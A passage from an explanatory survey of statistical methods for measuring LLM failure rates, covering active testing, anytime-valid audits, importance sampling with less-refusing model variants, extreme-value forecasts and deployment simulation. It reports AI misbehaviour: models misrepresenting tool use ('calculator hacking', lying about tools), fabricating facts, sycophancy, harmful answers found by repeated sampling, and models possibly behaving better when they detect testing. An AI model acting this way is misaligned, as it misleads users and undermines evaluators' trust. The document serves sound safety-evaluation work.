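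Language models add a difficulty, because their answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five strata by how much its answers differed in meaning. They needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than with uniform sampling for the same precision. To limit how unevenly they sampled questions, they added 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. That estimate can't exceed 0.5, so no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as another. They also tried an existing method that weights every question separately, but it didn't beat uniform sampling, because the smaller model was often confident about questions that were hard for the larger one.

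Some random checking has to continue as long as the judge is imperfect. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, for leaderboards where the next models to compare are chosen based on earlier votes. A better judge reduces the amount of random checking needed.

Choosing which outputs experts check can also help a team measure how well the LLM judge agrees with them. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing outputs and found that the estimate of agreement was up to 41% more precise than with random choice.

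### A simple method is hard to beat

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each of these refinements adds, using four pools of outputs that people had already labelled in full. In AlpacaFarm (648 pairs of responses), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017), people had said which response they preferred. In AttributedQA, they had judged whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions. In each simulated evaluation, the researchers revealed only the labels for the outputs selected for checking, usually a quarter of the pool, and compared the resulting estimate with the true average.

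The reference method sorts outputs into ten bins by the judge's score, samples each bin in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels. Without the bins, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference pools, and almost three times as high for one AttributedQA system.

After that, correcting the estimate with the judge's scores hardly helped. Even with the best possible weights, which a real team couldn't know, the squared error fell by only another 1.00–5.27%. Outputs in the same bin have similar scores, so the scores leave little to correct within each bin. With a pass-or-fail judge, as in the rare-failure example, they leave nothing to correct once the team has separated flagged from unflagged outputs.

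On AttributedQA, checking more answers where the judge seemed unsure reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave nearly perfect scores to one bin of answers, so the rule cut the checks in that bin from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 settings, so a team that doubts its judge's confidence should move back towards proportional allocation.

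A pilot could help, but it made the 95% intervals unreliable. The best version averaged the allocation learned from the pilot with the one based on the judge's scores. It had a lower squared error than the score-based allocation alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but its intervals contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time. On the preference pools, it improved on the score-based allocation in only one of eight settings.

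These intervals fail for two reasons. First, pooling all the labels biases the estimate, because a stratum whose pilot happens to look clean gets few further checks to correct it, while one whose pilot happens to look bad gets more. Second, the variance estimate is unstable when it comes from a few labels per stratum. Even with an unbiased way of combining the labels, the typical variance estimate was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, and the intervals contained the true value 85% to 93% of the time.

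Liu, Zou and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' robust method. It beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems but beat the ten-bin method for only four. It keeps to its labelling budget only on average, and went over it in about 48% of runs.

They advise starting with five to ten bins, or fewer if the budget is small, fixing the allocation before collecting any labels, and using the plain weighted average of the human labels. A team should add corrections or a pilot only if older labelled data show that they help, and should count the pilot labels towards the budget. It should also test the method on the decision it has to make. With 100 labels per system, the uncertainty-based allocation chose the wrong system as best 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation.

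This is good advice for quality ratings, where both outcomes are common, but it needs one change for rare failures. The team should check flagged answers at a much higher rate than the rest, while still keeping at least half of its checks for unflagged answers. In the rare-failure example, proportional allocation would spend only 1% of the checks on flagged answers and lose nearly all of the sixfold gain.

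### Why stopping at a good result breaks ordinary bounds

Teams also want to stop early if the first few hundred checks settle the question. But an ordinary 95% bound limits the risk of error to 5% only if the team looks at the data once. Each further look is another chance to get a good result by luck. In an earlier example, a second look raised the risk of passing a model with a 1% failure rate from 5% to 7.6%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false conclusion becomes certain if the team looks after every check and there is no limit on the number of checks.

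Stopping as soon as the results look favourable can produce many false claims, even in short tests. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing agents, shifted results from poker hands so that the true effect was exactly zero. With this stopping rule, 61% of 2,000 simulated evaluations still ended in a claimed effect, and half of those claims came within 59 hands.

*Anytime-valid* tests keep the risk below 5% whenever the team stops. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose the limit is 1% and the team hopes that the true failure rate is about 0.1%. It starts with an imaginary $1, and after each check multiplies its money by the probability of that result at a rate of 0.1%, divided by its probability at 1%:

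- a sound output multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091
- a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. At any higher rate, the team loses money on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), a player who starts with $1 in a fair or losing game, and can't go into debt, has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The team can therefore look at its balance after every check and certify the model as soon as the balance reaches $20.

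With no failures, that takes 332 checks (ln 20/ln(0.999/0.99) = 331.03, rounded up), compared with 299 in a fixed plan. With each failure, the team loses nine tenths of its money and needs about 254 more clean checks to win it back. The team can also bet on rates other than 0.1%, and the table compares that bet with a more modest one on 0.5%.

| | Fixed plan | Bet on 0.1% | Bet on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
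| Checks needed with no failures | 299 | 332 | 595 |
| Extra clean checks per failure | No failures allowed | 254 | 138 |
| Average checks to pass at a true rate of 0.1% | 299 (74% pass) | 445 | 690 |
| Average checks to pass at a true rate of 0.5% | 299 (22% pass) | About half never pass | 1,940 |

The bet on 0.1% suits a very reliable model, because it takes about 445 checks on average and an unlucky failure only delays the result. But if the true failure rate is 0.5%, that bet is too optimistic. A failure turns up about once every 200 checks, and the team needs about 254 checks without a failure to win back what it lost, so its money usually dwindles. The team may change its bet as it learns, as long as it fixes each bet before seeing the next result.

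The best way to choose outputs also changes when the team wants to stop early. If 90% of the checks go to flagged answers, an unflagged failure counts about ten times as much as it would in a random sample. The team then has to bet about a tenth as much so that one such failure can't put it into debt. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 3,000 checks without a failure, instead of 300.

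*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a method that addresses this problem when testing whether an update made a model better, worse or neither. Questions are checked one at a time, and those on which both versions give the same final answer need no check. For the rest, the chance of a check is at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction, even when the judge is confident. In the paper's experiments, the method needed fewer labels than every other method tested. Neyman allocation needed more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time, because it rarely checked the questions on which the judge was confident.

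### Letting testers follow their suspicions

Many testers try something, notice a weakness and look for more examples of it, rather than sampling at random. They can't estimate the average failure rate this way, but Zhou, Vossler and colleagues show that they can still draw a valid conclusion about whether a weak spot exists.

A failure mode here is a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of use and on which the system scores below a set threshold. The tester starts with $1. Before each check, they choose a group, draw a random input from it and bet that the system scores below the threshold on that group. If no failure mode exists, no way of choosing groups can make these bets profitable on average. The tester can therefore change groups or stop at any time. If they report a failure mode only when they reach $20, the risk of a false report is at most 5%.

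This can be very quick when the weakness is large. Suppose the threshold is 83% accuracy and the tester suspects that accuracy in one group is only 58%. Each error multiplies the money by 0.42/0.17, or about 2.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.58/0.83, or about 0.7. Four errors in a row would be enough, but the test takes about 20 checks on average.

In one experiment, the researchers lowered a simulated system's accuracy on chemistry questions. A tester who knew where the weakness was could confirm it in 15 to 25 checks. An automated tester that had to find the weakness needed more checks, but did much better than plans fixed in advance. The researchers also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human labels 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category.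 The automated tester learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the categories.

Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. A system passes when the method rejects the claim that this particular tester would find a failure mode within a set number of checks. The researchers prove that no valid test can usefully reject that claim before all those checks are done. In the chemistry experiment, the weaker testing plans often passed systems that did have a failure mode. The verdict was correct only in the sense that those plans had found nothing, but a buyer could easily read it as proof that the system was sound. A pass is close to proof only if the tester is good enough to find any failure mode that exists. Even then, it does not cover a group that makes up less than 5% of use, which for a general assistant could include every question about drug doses.

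## Can failures too rare to appear in the sample be measured?

Suppose the assistant fails on one answer in 10,000, which is 100 answers a day. A random sample of 3,000 answers has a 74% chance of containing no failures. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 960,000 checks and cost $16 million. Rare-event simulation, which has a long history in finance and manufacturing, can estimate such a rate with far fewer outputs. But the team has to control the model so that they can run it many times or sample from an altered version.

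The 100 daily failures could come about in two quite different ways. Perhaps 100 users ask a question that the model always gets wrong. Or perhaps the model gets every question right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and any user can be unlucky. Checking one answer per question can't tell these cases apart, because the failure rate is an average over inputs:

p = average of p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model fails on input x.

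The remedies differ, however. If the model always fails on a few inputs, asking again doesn't help, but the developer can look for those inputs and fix them. If it fails occasionally on every input, taking the majority of three answers cuts the failure rate from one in 10,000 to about three in 100 million. In that case, though, a user who wants a harmful answer can keep asking, and has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 attempts.

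In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeating a request reveals. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training, and used an AI judge to mark the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
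|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single answer used the model's most likely word at each step, while the 10,000 answers were generated with the usual randomness. The 74% is a share of requests, and the share of harmful answers could still be tiny. But a test with one answer per request would rate Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe, and would miss most of the requests that can lead to harmful answers.

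Small changes in wording can also change the failure rate greatly, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate over everything users might type. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but fresh samples confirmed the pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, at least one of 100 answers was harmful for 11% of requests in the original wording and 61% in the worst rewording.

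### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a second model that fails often, then gives each output a weight to correct for this. If P(x) is the probability that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) is the probability that the sampling model does, then

estimate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ)/n, with w = P(x)/Q(x)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound output. An output that the sampling model produces 1,000 times as often as the original model counts as one thousandth of an output. The estimate is right on average as long as the sampling model can produce every failure that the original can.

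Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 times, and the sampling model does so once in ten. If the sampling model makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, each has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 answers from the sampling model then contains about 50 harmful ones, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.01%, with a 95% margin of error of about a quarter of that value either way. Plain sampling would need about 555,000 answers to reach the same precision. With 500 answers, it would find no failures 95% of the time.

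For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each model that was much less likely to refuse, blended with the original to keep the two fairly close. The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for estimating how often answers to innocent questions contained flattery or made-up facts, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

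The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. If a failure has a probability of one in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 ordinary answers will contain one on average, but 37% of such samples will contain none. The main comparison left out requests whose reference sample contained no failures. The paper also lists an estimate of five in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to confirm by ordinary sampling.

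Importance sampling also requires the probability of each output under both models. A hospital that can only send questions to a commercial model and read the answers can't calculate the weights, so in practice only developers and auditors with access to the model's internals can use the method.

### When the weights mislead

The saving in the example depends on the sampling model making all harmful answers more likely by about the same factor. Suppose instead that the assistant can give a dangerous drug dose in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000. It can confuse milligrams with micrograms, or confuse two drugs with similar names. The sampling model confuses the units in 10% of its answers but the drugs in only one in 100,000.

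A sample of 500 answers will contain about 50 with the wrong unit, each with a weight of 0.0005. These give an estimate of 0.005%, half the true rate. In 99.5% of samples, no answer has the wrong drug, so the estimate stays at about 0.005%. In the other 0.5%, an answer with the wrong drug has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 1%, 100 times the true rate. The method is still right on average, but almost every team that used it would report half the true rate with a narrow margin of error.

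Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that explain this. As a share of the squared failure rate, it is

(1 − r + D)/(r × n)

where r is the share of the sampling model's outputs that are failures. D measures how unevenly the sampling model has raised the probabilities of different failures, and is zero if it has raised them all by the same factor. In the drug example, D is about 2,500, which makes the variance two and a half times as large as with plain sampling.

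The team can't see this in its own data, because all 50 failures in a typical sample have the same weight, which suggests that D is zero. Yang and colleagues stress that well-behaved weights don't prove that the sample covers every way of failing. A team should be suspicious of an estimate if different sampling models give different answers, or if one or two outputs account for most of the total weight, but an estimate that passes both tests can still be wrong.

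Long outputs make the problem worse, because the weight is a product over all the words. If the sampling model makes each word of a 100-word failure 5% less likely than the original model does, the failure has a weight of about 169. An agent that works for hours produces far more than 100 words, so the weights can be much larger.

Yang and colleagues train a sampling model to produce the failure more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely, such as a particular word appearing in the text. They did this by adding up the probability that the model gave the word at each step, without waiting for it to appear. Measuring a probability of one in a billion with a standard error of 10% of that value would take about 100 billion runs with plain sampling.

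For single-word events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the error bound that held for 95% of estimates averaged a factor of 16. That is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million, but much too rough to show that a model meets a limit when its failure rate is close to that limit. The larger of the two models in the study had only 2.6 billion parameters.

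### Finding the inputs that fail

Weights can also correct for choosing unusual inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999%), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used such weights to measure failure rates on school maths problems that models almost always solve. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions. They counted a version as a failure if the majority of several answers was wrong. Majority voting removes most occasional slips, so the remaining failures are mainly inputs that the model consistently gets wrong.

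These failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In two other examples, both from another model, a single value accounted for 81% of the failures in one and 86% in the other.

The method starts by choosing all values equally often. After each of ten batches, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. As in active sampling, part of the final sample is still drawn uniformly to limit the weights. If that part is a tenth, no failure can have a weight above 10.

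The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with a majority vote over 16 answers. On the same template with a majority vote over four, the saving was a factor of only 1.06. With a tenth of the sample drawn uniformly, the saving was less than a factor of three for more than half of the 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps little when failures are spread out.

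Even so, they could distinguish models that an ordinary benchmark would score as nearly perfect. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.0614%. A program can check the answers to these problems, so no AI judge was involved.

This would be harder to do for the assistant, because nobody can write its users' questions as a template with a known list of values. The method also can't use a batch without failures to direct its search. If the assistant fails only on questions about one unusual drug, the method has to sample a question about that drug before it can concentrate on it.

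In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton had already described this problem for inputs that make a model produce a particular next word. They note that a sample without failures can't show whether the probability of failure is one in ten billion or ten billion times smaller than that.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Another approach breaks a rare failure into a chain of more likely steps. For example, nine steps in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, have a combined probability of one in a billion. If a team can measure how often the model gets from each step to the next, it can multiply those rates to estimate the failure's probability without waiting for a one-in-a-billion event.

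Parulekar and Liu (July 2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to a model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it calculates its next word. They score each set of activations by how close it comes to producing the unwanted word. They discard the sets that score below a cutoff, copy the rest, and vary the copies slightly without letting their scores fall below the cutoff. Then they raise the cutoff and repeat. They estimate the probability of the unwanted word by multiplying together the shares that survived each round.

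The tests covered probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, in models with one to four layers. Earlier methods that searched through actual text often found no failures for the rarest words and so gave an estimate of zero, which the new method largely avoids. Another method that uses activations tends to overestimate. Whether the new method or this one did better depended on whether the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates. For a safety decision, an estimate that is too high may well be better than one that is too low.

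Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds. The method samples from a fitted approximation of the activations, and some activations it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type. The reference values are also uncertain because they come from 4.3 billion runs, which would contain only about four failures if the failure probability were one in a billion.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts a method from physics to work on partly written answers. Suppose the original model starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.1%. After every few words, the method groups the answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then brings the groups to a similar size. If ten answers that seem likely to fail have a total weight of 1% and their group needs 100, the method copies them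 at random until there are 100, each with a weight of 0.01%. In larger groups, it drops some answers and adds their weight to the answers that remain. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure.

The original model writes every word, so there is no sampling model to train. The estimate is right on average even when the method groups the answers badly, but bad grouping makes it less precise. On a story prompt where a small model produced toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000, the best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping at random was less than a fifth as efficient.

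Doubling the efficiency is a modest gain. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version's estimates still had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself. The paper reports that one version's average estimate was within 1% of the reference value, but that value comes from only about 13 failures in a million runs, so it could easily be off by 40%. The results on Llama-3.1-8B are more encouraging. For a request about illegal goods, where the reference rate was 0.25%, weighted ensemble sampling estimated 0.31%, while Angell and colleagues' method estimated 0.57% with the same number of samples.

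The main practical advantage of weighted ensemble sampling may be that a team can reuse the samples if it widens its definition of failure. This is useful because experts often change their minds about what counts as a failure once they have seen examples. Liu and colleagues first set up each method for severely toxic stories and then counted milder ones as well, which raised the reference rate to about 29 in 100,000. Weighted ensemble sampling gave between 28 and 33 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues' method gave 12 in 100,000, because its sampling model had concentrated on the severe cases.

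### Forecasting from the worst requests

All the methods so far measure failures on requests the team can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead try to predict how likely the worst request is to cause a failure in a much larger set than the team has tested. They first estimate p(x), the probability of failure, for each test request. Some requests will have a higher p(x) than others even if none has produced a failure yet, and they use the highest values to estimate how the risk grows with the number of requests.

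To extrapolate, they convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p(x))

*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the upper ends of many distributions have one of a few standard shapes. For one of these shapes, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit such a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests they expect in use.

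As a rough illustration using only two points, suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the highest probability of failure is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. On the line through these points, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 requests would then fail about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. If the highest test probability had been 0.3% instead, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be about 10%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

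In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method was too low in 72% of cases. It fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

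The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were very small, so the errors were slight in percentage points, but a small probability still matters when millions of people use the model.

These experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. This method needs neither repeated sampling nor an AI judge, but it misses every other way of saying the same thing. A smaller test sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average forecast error was only a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would fail more than half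 the time.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect extrapolation to work for billions of requests, but nobody has checked that, and the method assumes that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) argues more generally that estimates of how the extremes behave can easily mislead. It recommends deciding in advance how to check that the curve fits and that the result holds when the cut-off for "extreme" changes.

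Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a simpler forecast. If a share F of tested requests has a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.9%, for example, 1,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including one above the threshold. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the researchers split the reworded requests at random, which probably put versions of the same request in both halves. If no tested request exceeds the threshold, the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of new requests, whereas extrapolating from a fitted line can still give an estimate.

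A team could also try to make the model itself more predictable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training a model so that Jones and colleagues' method forecasts its risks more accurately. The paper also notes that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if they are severe. An agent that might delete files, for example, should only be tested this way when isolated from real systems.

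### What human checks add

Most of these methods are designed to save model runs, which are cheap compared with expert time. Importance sampling can also save human checks, because it makes failures common in the sample. In the example where 10% of the sampling model's answers are harmful, experts could check all 500 answers for about $8,300, at ten minutes each and $100 an hour. Plain sampling would need 555,000 answers for the same precision, and checking them would cost over $9 million.

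False alarms are again a problem, because importance sampling corrects for the sampling model but not for the checker's mistakes. The table shows the failure rate that importance sampling would give, with enough samples, if the checker or AI judge catches 90% of failures.

| True failures per million | Reported, 1% false-alarm rate | Reported, 0.1% false-alarm rate | Reported, 0.001% false-alarm rate |
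|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,890 | 1,899 | 910 |
| 100 | 10,089 | 1,090 | 100 |
| 1 | 10,001 | 1,001 | 11 |

In a small sample, a single false alarm can make the estimate jump. A sound answer in the example has an average weight of about 1.1, while a real failure has a weight of 0.001. One false alarm among 500 answers therefore adds about 0.22 percentage points to the estimate, which is 22 times the true rate. Experts should check the marked answers with the largest weights first, because one mistake among them can outweigh all the real failures.

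The cheapest plan is to have an AI judge check the 500 answers and experts recheck only the ones it flags. That takes about 50 expert checks and costs about $830. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and experts wrongly confirm 1% of its false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.001%, as in the last column of the table. But the experts may well be fooled by the same answers as the judge, which would make the combined rate higher.

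Checking the remaining 450 answers would cost another $7,500 and show which failures the judge missed. This is a good way to measure the judge's sensitivity without planting failures, because the sampling model produces about 50 failures in 500 answers. Their weights show how typical they are of the original model. But checking these answers can't show whether the judge would catch kinds of failure that the sampling model never produces.

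Forecasts based on the worst requests need human checks of the answers that the judge marked as failures for those requests. Suppose a team samples 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, and the judge wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures. Even if the model never fails, more than ten requests will get at least five marks each by chance. The ten highest requests would all appear to fail at least 5% of the time, and the team would fit its line entirely to the judge's mistakes. Rechecking the marked answers for those ten requests would take 50 to 60 checks and cost less than $1,000.

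The same concern applies to the 74% of requests for which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge with a false-alarm rate of only 0.01% would mark at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The result for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring, because the judge marked an answer for only 17.9% of requests. That implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.002% if false alarms were equally likely on every answer. The rate could be higher for Llama's answers. Experts could settle the matter by checking one marked answer for each of the roughly 232 requests that had one, which would cost only about $3,900.

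The studies that estimated failure rates as low as one in a billion all used failures that a program can recognise without error, such as the appearance of a particular word in the output. Few of the failures that worry a hospital can be recognised this way. If a failure is obvious once someone points to it, such as a dose ten times too high, careful rechecking can remove nearly all false alarms, and importance sampling can then measure very low rates. If experts disagree about whether ten answers in every million are failures, a failure rate of one in a million has no definite value, however the answers are sampled.

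## Does a bound from tests hold once the model is in use?

Suppose experts check 299 of the assistant's answers in March and find them all sound. They can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A hospital that starts using the assistant in September needs the rate in September, and the March bound may no longer apply because people may ask different questions by then or the developer may have updated the model. The March result may also have been misleading, because the developer had used the same questions to improve the model, or because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual.

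### When the uses change

A failure rate is an average over the questions people ask, so it can change even if the model doesn't. If no kind of question becomes more than twice as common, the rate can at most double, and a bound of 1% becomes a bound of 2%. This limit doesn't hold if people start asking kinds of questions that nobody asked before.

Suppose the assistant starts accepting photos of prescriptions, and these soon make up 5% of questions. If the model got every one of them wrong, the overall failure rate could be almost 6%. Checking 36 photo questions without finding a failure would lower the bound to about 1.7% and cost $600, at ten minutes a check and $100 an hour. This assumes that the other 95% of questions haven't changed. Checking a new random sample of 299 questions, drawn from all current ones, would avoid that assumption and restore the 1% bound if it found no failures.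 It would cost $5,000.

A model's rate of misbehaviour can change quickly while it is in use. In a study for OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Rates typically varied more while one version was in use than they changed from one version to the next, though the biggest changes came with new versions. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in how people used the models may explain only part of the variation.

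A team can keep a bound current by checking a few random answers every day, but it will notice problems late. Ten checks a day cost about $61,000 a year. If the failure rate jumps to 1%, it takes 30 days at that pace to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the assistant would give 300,000 bad answers in that time. Doing 299 checks a day shortens the delay to one day but costs $1.8 million a year.

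### When the model is updated

A bound covers only the version that the experts checked. In Williams and colleagues' data, hateful content appeared in 11 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38 from GPT-5.1, 18 from GPT-5.2 and 39 from GPT-5.4. Updates can also introduce new failures, such as what OpenAI calls calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

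The direct remedy is to check another 299 answers from each new version and find no failures. With monthly updates, that costs $60,000 a year at ten minutes a check, or $1.8 million at five hours a check. A cheaper option is to give the new version the same 299 questions and have experts check only the answers that changed in substance. If 60 answers changed, this would cost $1,000 per update at ten minutes a check. This option works only if the questions still represent current use and the developer hasn't used them to improve the new version.

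### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer would rather know the failure rate before release, when there are no real conversations with the new version to sample. In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to estimate it, called Deployment Simulation:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
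3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have AI graders mark every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies they mark is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful or forbidden content, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The results don't cover business accounts, coding agents or conversations with attached files, which were excluded.

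Deployment Simulation was good at predicting which failures would become more or less common. OpenAI compared it with the company's usual test, which uses deliberately hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three updates, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the usual test predicted 7 (54%).

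Deployment Simulation was right in all five cases where only one of the two methods was right. If the methods were equally good, that would happen one time in 32. But three of the five cases concern extremism, where the hard prompts had produced a failure rate of zero for every model and so could not predict any change. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

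OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A few were much further off, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show.

| Marked replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
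| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. The method predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

Overall, the method's predictions were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether the method was better). The method did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI stresses the large changes, which matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which changes will be large.

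The timing also weakens the evidence a little. OpenAI registered forecasts before releasing GPT-5.4. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, it replaced them with forecasts from an improved replay. In the final comparison, Deployment Simulation did better than the hard prompts' estimated rates for 6 of 9 kinds (p = 0.047). The team made corrections to this comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmation.

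Most of the large errors came from the replay. When the team used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, some rates still differed from the real ones, even though the model and the uses were the same. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software and the live service, which they have since fixed. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that users' habits didn't change enough between the two versions to ruin the forecasts.

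### How rare a failure the replay can find

Before looking at the results, OpenAI calculated that a new kind of misbehaviour would have to appear in about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000, for its audit to find it. The calculation assumes that the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and that there are at most ten new kinds. Dividing the 5% risk of error among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. A failure that occurs 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%.

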